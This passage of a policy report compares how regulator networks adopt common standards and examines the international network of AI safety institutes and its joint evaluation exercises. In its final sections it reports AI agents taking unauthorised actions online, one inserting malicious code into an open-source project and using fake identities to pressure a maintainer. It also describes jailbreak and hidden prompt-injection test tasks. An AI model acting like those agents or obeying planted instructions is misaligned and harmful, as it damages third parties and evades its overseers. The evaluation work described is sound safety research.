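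Between 2002 and 2007, a regulator whose partners had all signed was about eight times as likely to sign at any given time as a similar one whose partners had not. For 2007 to 2011 the ratio was about 28, though that estimate is very imprecise. How well connected the partners were made no measurable difference. This does not necessarily contradict Bach and Newman's finding about powerful regulators, because van der Heijden and Schalk measured power by the number of a regulator's partners, while the American regulator's power comes largely from the size of its market.

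All 104 regulators had signed by the time van der Heijden and Schalk collected their data, so their study also explains when regulators adopted a standard, not whether they would. The regulators were under pressure from IOSCO as well as from their partners. IOSCO threatened to make signing a condition of membership from 2010. It had no authority over any government, but it could decide who sat on its own committees, and according to Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation*, it also decided to stop non-signatories from nominating candidates for its leadership.

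The agreement also seems to have improved the enforcement of securities laws across borders, according to Roger Silvers's research, which he described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2018.

### Why some standards are harder to keep

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Verdier argues that the type of problem largely determines whether a network succeeds. Regulators answer to their own governments, courts and industries, so they cannot simply pursue what is best for the world. Networks do well at coordination problems, in which every country benefits from doing the same thing, but have trouble when a standard benefits some countries more than others or when a country can gain by quietly dropping it.

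The table shows this with invented numbers for two countries, A and B. In each pair, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | Shared codes for reporting faulty products | Minimum capital for banks |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the standard | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A follows it | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |
| Only B follows it | 1, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Neither follows it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If country A uses the reporting codes, country B gets 3 by using them too and only 1 by keeping its own, so B has no reason to cheat. But neither country wants to switch first, because a country that switches alone gets nothing. A network can solve this by getting them to switch together.

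Bank capital standards, by contrast, create what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If A makes its banks hold more capital, B can let its own banks hold less, lend more cheaply and take business from A's. B then gets 4 instead of 3. If A doesn't follow the standard, B is still better off ignoring it, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for A, so both countries ignore the standard and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had followed it.

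Unequal gains cause disputes earlier, while the members are still drafting. Suppose the reporting codes closely follow A's existing system, so that A gains 4 and B gains 2. B would still rather use them than stay out, but it will argue for codes based on its own system. In trade talks, A could compensate B with a concession on something else, such as tariffs, but a securities regulator has no tariffs to offer. Verdier therefore expects members either to weaken the text until nobody objects or to accept what the most powerful countries want.

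Countries in a prisoner's dilemma are more likely to cooperate if they deal with each other for years. A may keep to the standard if it expects B to retaliate against cheating. But B has to notice the cheating and be able to respond, and Verdier doubted that networks could monitor or enforce their standards.

The legal scholar David Zaring defended networks in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). He argued that critics should compare networks with the alternatives, such as treaties, which countries also break. He also thought coordination was valuable in itself, and that specialists might spot opportunities for it that diplomats would miss. But he conceded that networks "do not work when we would most like them to work", citing the financial crisis then under way.

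### The Basel Committee's capital standards

Verdier's main example of a standard that members found hard to keep concerned bank capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee's 1988 standard required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

According to Verdier, the standard raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. The simple table would not predict this. One likely reason is that Britain and the United States had agreed on a common standard between themselves in 1987, and foreign banks that wanted to do business in London or New York could expect to face it. This made staying out less attractive to other countries.

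Banks then gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply the standard more loosely, and the committee could do little to stop this. Verdier writes that banking interests also drove the next version, Basel II, which brought the requirements closer to banks' own methods of managing risk. Under the 1988 standard, a €100 loan to a company normally counted in full and required €8 of capital. Under Basel II, a large bank could use its own model if its regulator approved. If the model gave the loan half the weight, the bank needed only €4 of capital.

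Zaring emphasized the early success more than the later disagreements. Both readings fit the record, but a capital standard has to work in a crisis, and by 2008 many banks had too little capital to absorb their losses.

After the crisis, the committee agreed on stricter standards, known as Basel III, and set up the kind of monitoring that Verdier had found missing. Since 2012, teams from other members have assessed each member's rules and published a grade on a four-level scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Most members have received one of the top two grades, and several corrected their rules during their assessments.

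The reviews had less effect where a member had a strong reason to deviate. In December 2014 the assessors graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because it had exempted banks from a capital charge on many of their derivatives contracts with companies, pension funds and governments. The exemption made these contracts cheaper for European customers. The EU kept the exemption when it revised its rules in 2024.

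The regulators wrote a detailed standard despite the temptation to cheat. Verdier (2013) later noted that the rules on bank capital were detailed, while networks had long made negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies. His theory seems to explain what happens after members agree on a text better than it explains which subjects they will agree on.

### Technical standards for medicines and medical devices

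The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes technical standards for medicines. Drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990, and regulators from other countries joined later. Experts from regulators and industry draft each guideline together, but only the regulators adopt the final text, and each then puts it into effect under its own law. This can take only months. ICH completed a new edition of its guideline on clinical trials in January 2025, the EU began to apply it in July, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in September.

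ICH's best-known product is the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for applications to sell a medicine. Companies previously had to rearrange the same test results for each country. Agreeing on a layout is a coordination problem, since each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve the medicine and none can take business from the others by using a different layout. ICH also admits only regulators that have already implemented three basic guidelines, on clinical trials, on how medicines keep in storage and on the manufacture of active ingredients. High adoption among its members is therefore partly a result of this entry requirement.

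The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) covers products from pacemakers to diagnostic software. Its 12 members include the United States, the EU, China and Russia, and each decides for itself whether to implement a document. They report every year on what they have done. A member counts as having "implemented" a document if it follows all the relevant elements, and as having "partly implemented" it if it leaves some out or applies it to fewer products. In its September 2026 report, IMDRF (2026) gives the following results for four of its documents, based on the members' own answers:

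| Document | Implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes for reporting injuries and malfunctions | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Principles for machine learning | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Common layout for applications (devices other than laboratory tests) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Lists of the software components in a device | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The reporting codes fit Verdier's argument well. If every country uses the same code for a broken battery, a manufacturer can notice sooner that the fault is occurring in several countries. Pugh and Loh (2026), in *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance*, note that Brazil's new system for reports from hospitals and users requires one of the codes.

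The common layout should be as easy to coordinate on as the Common Technical Document, yet the EU, Japan, Britain, Australia and Switzerland have not implemented it. The EU's reason may be that private certification companies, not regulators, examine most applications for riskier devices there. Regulators may not adopt a standard that doesn't suit the way their country already works, even if nobody would gain from breaking it.

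### The principles for machine learning

IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) is a finished AI standard from a regulator network. It contains ten principles on a few pages. One is that developers should keep training data separate from test data. If a company trains a model to find tumours and then tests it on other scans of the same patients, the model may score higher than it would on new patients because it has learned to recognise features of the original ones.

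Another principle is to test the doctor and the software together, because a doctor who trusts the software too much may overlook its mistakes. The document also calls for data that represent the intended patients, clear information for users and continued monitoring once the device is in use.

None of the principles includes a pass mark. Developers need "a sample of adequate size" and "an appropriate level" of monitoring, but each regulator decides what is adequate or appropriate. Two regulators could follow all ten principles and still disagree about whether to approve the same device.

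The principles also required little negotiation. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) calls them "practically identical" to a set that the American, British and Canadian regulators had issued in 2021, so these three members were mostly endorsing their own work. The American regulator's web page, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, now refers readers to the new version.

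The other nine members are a better test. In September 2025, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland reported that they had implemented the principles (IMDRF, 2025). A year later, China and Singapore had also implemented them. Australia had implemented them partly, and Brazil and Russia not at all. Six out of nine in under two years is fast for a voluntary text. Notably, the six include China, which does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes. But the members assessed their own implementation, and IMDRF does not list what any of them changed.

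In April 2026 the forum published a longer draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. It covers more specific risks, such as a device performing worse after another company changes the general-purpose model inside it. It also has a stronger disclaimer, which states that the draft is neither regulation nor guidance and "does not imply a convergence of regulations across jurisdictions". The regulators have so far been more willing to commit to broad principles than to technical detail.

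### Conditions that favour adoption

The evidence supports six conditions, but researchers have tested only one of them well:

- **Members work with one another directly and often (well tested).** All three statistical studies support some version of this. They cover only securities regulators, and two of them mainly explain how soon members adopt a standard.
- **No member gains by dropping the standard while others keep it (partly tested).** Verdier's case studies and the reporting codes for medical devices support this, but it has not had a statistical test as thorough as those of network ties.
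- **Members check one another's rules and publish the results (partly tested).** The Basel assessments led to corrections, but did not make the EU give up its exemption for derivatives.
- **A member that refuses loses influence in the network (weakly tested).** The number of regulators that had signed IOSCO's agreement rose from 48 in 2008 to 91 in 2012, but the financial crisis may have caused much of the increase.
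- **The standard suits existing national procedures and requires little change (weakly tested).** The evidence comes mainly from the device regulators' reports on themselves.
- **Members can make the standard binding at home (untested here).** This mattered in the Working Party's dealings with Google. But the networks in these studies consisted of regulators, so the results cannot show how often bodies without such powers, like most AI safety institutes, would adopt a common standard.

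## What the national AI safety institutes can do as a network

Regulators of banks, stock markets and medicines can usually make a standard binding at home once they have agreed on it. Most AI safety institutes can only test and advise. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which since August 2026 has been able to penalize developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

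### The members' legal position

The table covers every member of the institute network except Kenya. "Voluntary" means a developer decides whether to let the institute test a model before release.

| Member | Where the institute sits | Main work | Access to models | Power to compel or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission (AI Office) | enforcement, evaluation | can require it | orders and fines |
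| United Kingdom | science and technology ministry | testing, research | voluntary | none |
| United States | Department of Commerce, within NIST | testing, voluntary standards | voluntary | none |
| South Korea | state research institute under the science ministry | testing, research | voluntary | none of its own, but the ministry can investigate and fine |
| Japan | under the government's science and technology council | testing, standards | voluntary | none |
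| Canada | industry ministry | research, testing | voluntary | none |
| Australia | industry ministry | testing, advice to government | voluntary | none |
| France | joint body of existing agencies, led by the defence secretariat and the economy ministry | evaluation research | voluntary | none of its own |
| Singapore | university research centre with government funding | research, testing | voluntary | none |

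*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, using access that companies grant voluntarily. But the institute cannot make a company hand over a model without new legislation.

Most institutes are also closer to their governments than the privacy authorities were. The Directive required those authorities to act with complete independence, but the British AI Security Institute is a directorate of a ministry, so the government can change its priorities. Its staff may agree on a text with foreign colleagues and then find that ministers want something else.

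South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to the EU's law. It leaves enforcement to the science ministry, which can investigate and fine companies, while the institute studies risks and tests models. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

### What the EU can demand from developers

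The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office exercises the enforcement powers on the Commission's behalf. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the main ones. The Office can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

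These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Because one office supervises all these developers, they can't choose a lenient national authority, as critics accused technology companies of doing under data protection law.

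The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, had to answer extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before August and sees the requests as the end of that period.

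The next dispute may be about what the Act covers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, hacked other companies. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this.

Staffing is another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Because the Office has strong powers but few testers, it has good reason to use methods that other institutes have already developed.

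### The American center

The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

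ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a small organisation in some disorder. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the center. Two former officials said the center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the center to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope it will bring more money and attention.

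The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why. The other members of the network also have reason to want an answer, because they can't compare their results with American ones they never see.

The US government still relies on voluntary testing. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for measuring how well advanced models can hack, but companies don't have to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

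### How the network runs

The network's mission statement of November 2024 named four priorities: research, testing, common guidance, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) describes what the members promised to share, including research findings, domestic test results, ways of interpreting those results, and technical tools. They would share them "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each member.

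The network usually meets when many specialists are already in the same city. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 during NeurIPS, and in Seoul in July 2026 alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, both among the largest AI research conferences. AISI reports that companies and civil society groups also took part in Seoul. The Working Party gave outsiders a much smaller role, but outside experts probably matter more to this network because much of the knowledge about testing AI models is in companies and universities. The members also run joint tests and write common guidance, and AISI expects the next texts to focus particularly on AI agents.

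Britain coordinates the network but cannot give the other members instructions, and its influence comes mostly from the work of its institute. The British institute has one of the larger budgets and publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes use Inspect, including the American one, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Institutes that run their tests on the same software already share some of their method, even without a formal agreement.

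### Why the network dropped "safety" from its name

The members explained their new name only in general terms. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and to the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. It also presents reliable testing as a way to build public trust, so that more people and businesses adopt AI. These reasons explain why the members added "measurement" to the name, but not why they dropped "safety".

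Part of the explanation is probably political. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States dropped "Safety" from its institute's name four months later. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) cites the American change as an example of how easily a new government can redirect an institute. The American center's revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. It would have been awkward for the center to promote a network under a name that its government had just abandoned.

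The new name has an advantage, because governments that disagree about which risks matter most can still agree on how to measure what a model can do. But a network devoted to measurement has less reason to decide which results are worrying, and deciding that is the harder part of setting a capability threshold.

### When Washington asked developers to wait

In September 2026 the British institute temporarily lost early access to new American models. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked developers to withhold models from the institute until American agencies had finished reviewing them. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan,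 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies."

The US government had reversed its position by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The interruption had lasted 17 days. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute.

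There is a reasonable case for letting American agencies go first. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a government will want to repair its own systems before more people can use it. But Britain is a close ally of the United States and coordinates the network. If it can lose access because of a mere request, members with fewer experts and weaker ties to Washington have even less assurance of access.

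By July 2026, the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). A foreign institute that wants to test an American model early may therefore need the American government's agreement as well as the developer's.

Verdier's distinction between types of problem helps explain why the members can agree on methods but still disagree about access. If every institute reports test results in the same way, they all benefit, and none gains by doing it differently. Early access is more like a competition, because a government that learns first what a model can do has a head start on defending its own systems, and perhaps on attacking others. It loses some of that advantage with each country it shares access with.

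### National interests and dependence on developers

The United States openly wants to shape the network's work. NIST says that the center takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the center will keep advocating for US interests. NIST also says that the members' preliminary consensus on automated tests, published in February 2026, reflects many of the center's efforts.

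Other governments presumably pursue their interests too, and a text with American origins can still spread, as the medical device regulators' principles for machine learning did. A conflict would arise if a common test put American developers at a disadvantage. NIST promises to support both gold-standard measurement and the national interest, but it has not described how it would choose between them.

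The institutes depend on developers for access to models, which affects what they are willing to say. Wählisch notes that an institute that criticizes a company too forcefully may lose access to its next model. The company can mention in its own reports that a government tested the model, without revealing what the testers found or whether they considered the company's response adequate. The privacy authorities had less to fear from Google, because it could not legally shut them out.

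### Commercial and national secrets

Even an institute with good access can't always pass on what it learns. A developer may show the British institute a model months before release, when its performance is still commercially sensitive. If the institute shares its results with nine other governments, a leak becomes more likely. Thurnherr warns that companies might then stop sharing information they aren't legally required to provide.

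The EU's stronger powers do not remove this problem. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep companies' confidential information secret. The Commission may share this information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if an agreement protects it. Most of the institutes are not regulatory authorities, so the AI Office probably could not send them a company's documents under this rule.

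Testing whether a model could help somebody build a chemical weapon requires knowing which steps are difficult, and part of that knowledge is classified. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, which also includes New Zealand. These four countries may be able to share such tests with one another, but not with Kenya, Singapore or the EU.

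Unclassified tests can be sensitive too. A method that gets a dangerous answer from a model in an evaluation could also help a criminal, and developers could train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate its score. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian institute argued in a contribution to the network's work that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details such as weapons datasets and ways around a model's safeguards.

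The institutes can publish the general rules for a test of dangerous capabilities, but they may have to keep the questions to themselves. The Working Party, by contrast, could publish its whole test for personal data, with examples, and that test worked better when more companies understood it.

### What Britain and the United States could share

Thurnherr proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the network. They should share anything useful unless it might contain a company's proprietary information, or a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. In those cases, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If the risks are unclear, they should decide case by case.

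Applied to the institutes' work, this gives three groups:

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| standards for evaluations | detailed evaluation methods | test results before a model's release |
| standards for managing risks | test results after a model's release | access to unreleased models |
| evaluation software | early research results | model weights and other trade secrets |
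| definitions of AI incidents | risk estimates and forecasts | detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers |
| lessons about running an institute | | |

Suppose the British institute tests a new model on 200 biology tasks a month before its release and finds that the model does much better with a search tool. A rule that evaluators should always report which tools a model had is a standard for evaluations, so the institute could share it with every member immediately. It would decide separately whether to share the tasks and exact prompts. It would withhold the score until the company released the model, and then decide how much detail to share.

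Thurnherr expects sharing to also benefit the two larger institutes. Developers would face fewer conflicting demands, countries would be less able to attract them with weak standards, and more institutes could contribute to the research. Thurnherr also lists some drawbacks. If all the institutes use the same methods, they may all miss the same mistake, and a strategy is harder to change once several governments have built on it.

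The proposal is a sensible way to limit leaks, but it makes verification difficult. Two institutes can adopt the same evaluation standard and still get different results because they used different tasks or because one put more effort into finding good prompts. To find out why, they have to compare detailed methods, which Thurnherr proposes sharing only case by case. The Basel Committee can assess how its members apply a capital standard because their banking rules are public. An equivalent review of the institutes would probably have to take place in a small group with security clearances.

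Lessons from failures are easier to share, and the British institute provided one in July 2026. Wählisch describes how AI agents the institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. One of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Its staff discovered the problem themselves, published an account and set out to change their procedures. Any institute that tests agents could use that account, which revealed nothing secret about how to build a better model.

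### China and other countries outside the network

China is the most important country outside the network. In 2024 it had something like a counterpart to the institutes, the Chinese AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research organisations launched another, the China AI Safety and Development Association. China could not easily join the institutes' network now. One of the American center's stated aims in the network is to counter authoritarian influence, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart in recent AI diplomacy.

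The institutes can still test many Chinese models, because the developers let anyone download them. The British AI Security Institute measured how well two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could carry out cyberattacks. The two models performed about as well as the best models with private weights had four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

Testing a model after its release cannot replace cooperation, because by then the developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. For a common threshold to influence Chinese developers before release, the institutes would need China to accept their measurements. The medical device forum shows that China will adopt a common AI text when it belongs to the group that writes it. But tests of hacking or weapons skills are much harder to share with a rival than principles for diagnostic software,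 because they could reveal a country's strengths and weaknesses.

India has an institute of its own but is not among the ten members either.

Germany may be easier to include. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, DE-AISI, to analyse advanced models and work with foreign partners towards common standards. Wählisch reports that Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it.

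The German government has not yet settled the mandate of its AI safety institute. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants a research body that focuses on threats to national security and technological sovereignty and stays out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a wider remit that includes privacy, health care and employment. The narrower mandate would fit more easily into the network, whose members mostly test and advise.

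Wählisch's main concern is what happens after the German institute finds a serious risk. Somebody has to decide which authority can order a company to act and when to inform the public. Germany has an advantage over Britain because the EU's AI Office can already take action against developers that offer their models in Germany. If the government gives the institute a clear way to pass its findings to the AI Office, the institute could have more influence over a developer than the larger British institute has, even without enforcement powers of its own.

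## How the institutes are agreeing on evaluation methods

The institutes began their common work with testing methods, on which they have little reason to compete. Between October 2024 and July 2025, members of the network held three joint exercises in which several institutes tested the same models to compare their methods. Most of the models had weights that anyone could download, so the institutes rarely needed a developer's permission. They were more interested in why scores differed between institutes than in the scores themselves.

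### One model, three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first exercise in October and November 2024, testing Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on three public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that anyone can reuse. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU tests general knowledge in 14 languages.

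On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and the Singaporeans used the same eight examples, yet the Americans measured 96.4% accuracy and the Singaporeans 89.9%.

The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs picked the final answer out of the text in different ways. Either difference can make a correct answer count as wrong. For example, a program that looks for a number after the words "the answer is" may miss the answer in "so she has 18 apples left". After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

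The gap on the reading test was wider. The American team measured a score of 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The teams had prompted the model differently, but none had made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two had given it basic ones.

Debugging could not close this gap because the teams had chosen to measure different things. The British result is closer to what an ordinary user would get from a plain question, while the American result is closer to what the model can do with expert help. Both are useful, but a common standard has to specify which one to measure. If a capability threshold were set at 80 on this scale, the same model would score above it in the American test and below it in the British and Singaporean tests.

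Only the American institute ran the language benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in other languages. The members concluded that they should involve native speakers in future.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The members tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Native speakers had a large role in the exercise, and the results came out in February 2025.

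Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third model and human annotators then independently judged whether each response was acceptable.

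Humans judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

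The automated judge disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man at a known address could be used for a DNA test. The model suggested consulting a professional but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted this because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

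Some disagreements were about law and culture. The Canadian institute assessed the Cantonese responses from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so even a correct translation of the prompt did not test for infringement there. Because their laws differ, the members may need to rewrite some test questions for each country.

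The second exercise also had a cybersecurity strand. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the members tested Mistral Large with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks, which required it to use software tools over several steps.

### Judging what an agent does

The third exercise, in July 2025, was entirely about agents. Every member except the United States took part, nine in all. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity.

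In the Singaporean strand, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The members added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password.

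The agents' tools only simulated real ones, so no money moved. The agents sometimes detected the simulation. One invented an identity, used it to fill in an official application, and then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly.

The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, but the members had changed the models, tasks and risks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

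The automated judges did worse too. One judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on about 23–41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most types of task.

The judges made some crude errors, such as classifying as harmless a task to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Other cases were less clear. When an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human annotators failed it for having started, but some judges passed it because it had not finished.

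The judges' mistakes mostly went in the same direction. If a judge disagrees with humans on 25 of 100 tasks, and is too lenient on 20 of them and too strict on five, its pass rate will be 15 points too high. If the errors were balanced, the pass rate would be about right, although many individual verdicts would be wrong. In most languages the judges were too lenient, so an institute that relied on them alone would make a model look safer than it is. In Mandarin they were too strict, which would also distort comparisons between languages.

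Human judgement is also imperfect. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. The Canadian team found that both models often completed harmful tasks in English but only got partway in Farsi, because they failed to operate the tools. This made them look safer in Farsi on some tasks. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

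### Breaking into practice systems

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on two benchmarks of "capture the flag" problems, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, for example by decrypting a file. Cybench has 40 problems of professional difficulty, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the Office ran tests itself. This gave the Office, the only member of the network that can fine AI developers, practice with the common methods.

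The three institutes first agreed on a set-up. Each model had ten attempts at each problem and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | What they tried | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (how random the model's choices are) | values from 0.55 to 1.15 | high values lowered one model's scores |
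| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | almost none |
| Instructions | extra advice on how to reason | no significant effect |
| Tools | removing the Python tool or the command-line tools | no significant effect |
| Number of attempts | up to ten | results became steadier up to about five attempts |

The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any of these settings. In one set of runs, the better model solved 67.5% of the Intercode problems and 10.5% of the Cybench problems.

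The ranges of uncertainty in this exercise were wide enough to hide moderate effects, so its results do not necessarily contradict the first exercise, in which small changes in set-up shifted scores by several points. A setting can also have an effect that does not show up in the success rate. When the institutes removed the Python tool, the agents found other ways to run the same code, but on Intercode one model's token use rose about 13-fold and the other's about 120-fold. An institute with a tighter token limit would probably have recorded more failures.

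The exercise also showed how easily testers can mix up their own results. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, high temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F almost unaffected. The same report's summary of key findings and UK AISI's account both swap the two models.

Some failures came mostly from technical faults in the test setup. In one Intercode problem, the instructions were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the transcripts for error messages found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. These faults may have made the scores too low, though a more capable model might have worked around many of them.

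### What a common test has to specify

A common standard that only named the benchmark would leave most of these choices open, including how to count repeated attempts. Two institutes with identical transcripts could publish very different scores because they count attempts differently. If a model solves a problem in three of ten attempts, an institute that averages the attempts scores it 30% on that problem, while one that counts any success as a solution scores it 100%. In the third exercise, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 Intercode problems, and the other model did so for 39.

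Both scoring rules are valid, but they suit different purposes, so the institutes have to agree on what a test is for before they can agree on how to score it. The average over repeated attempts is more informative for a company that wants a dependable assistant. A government worried about hackers may prefer to count any success, because an attacker can keep trying.

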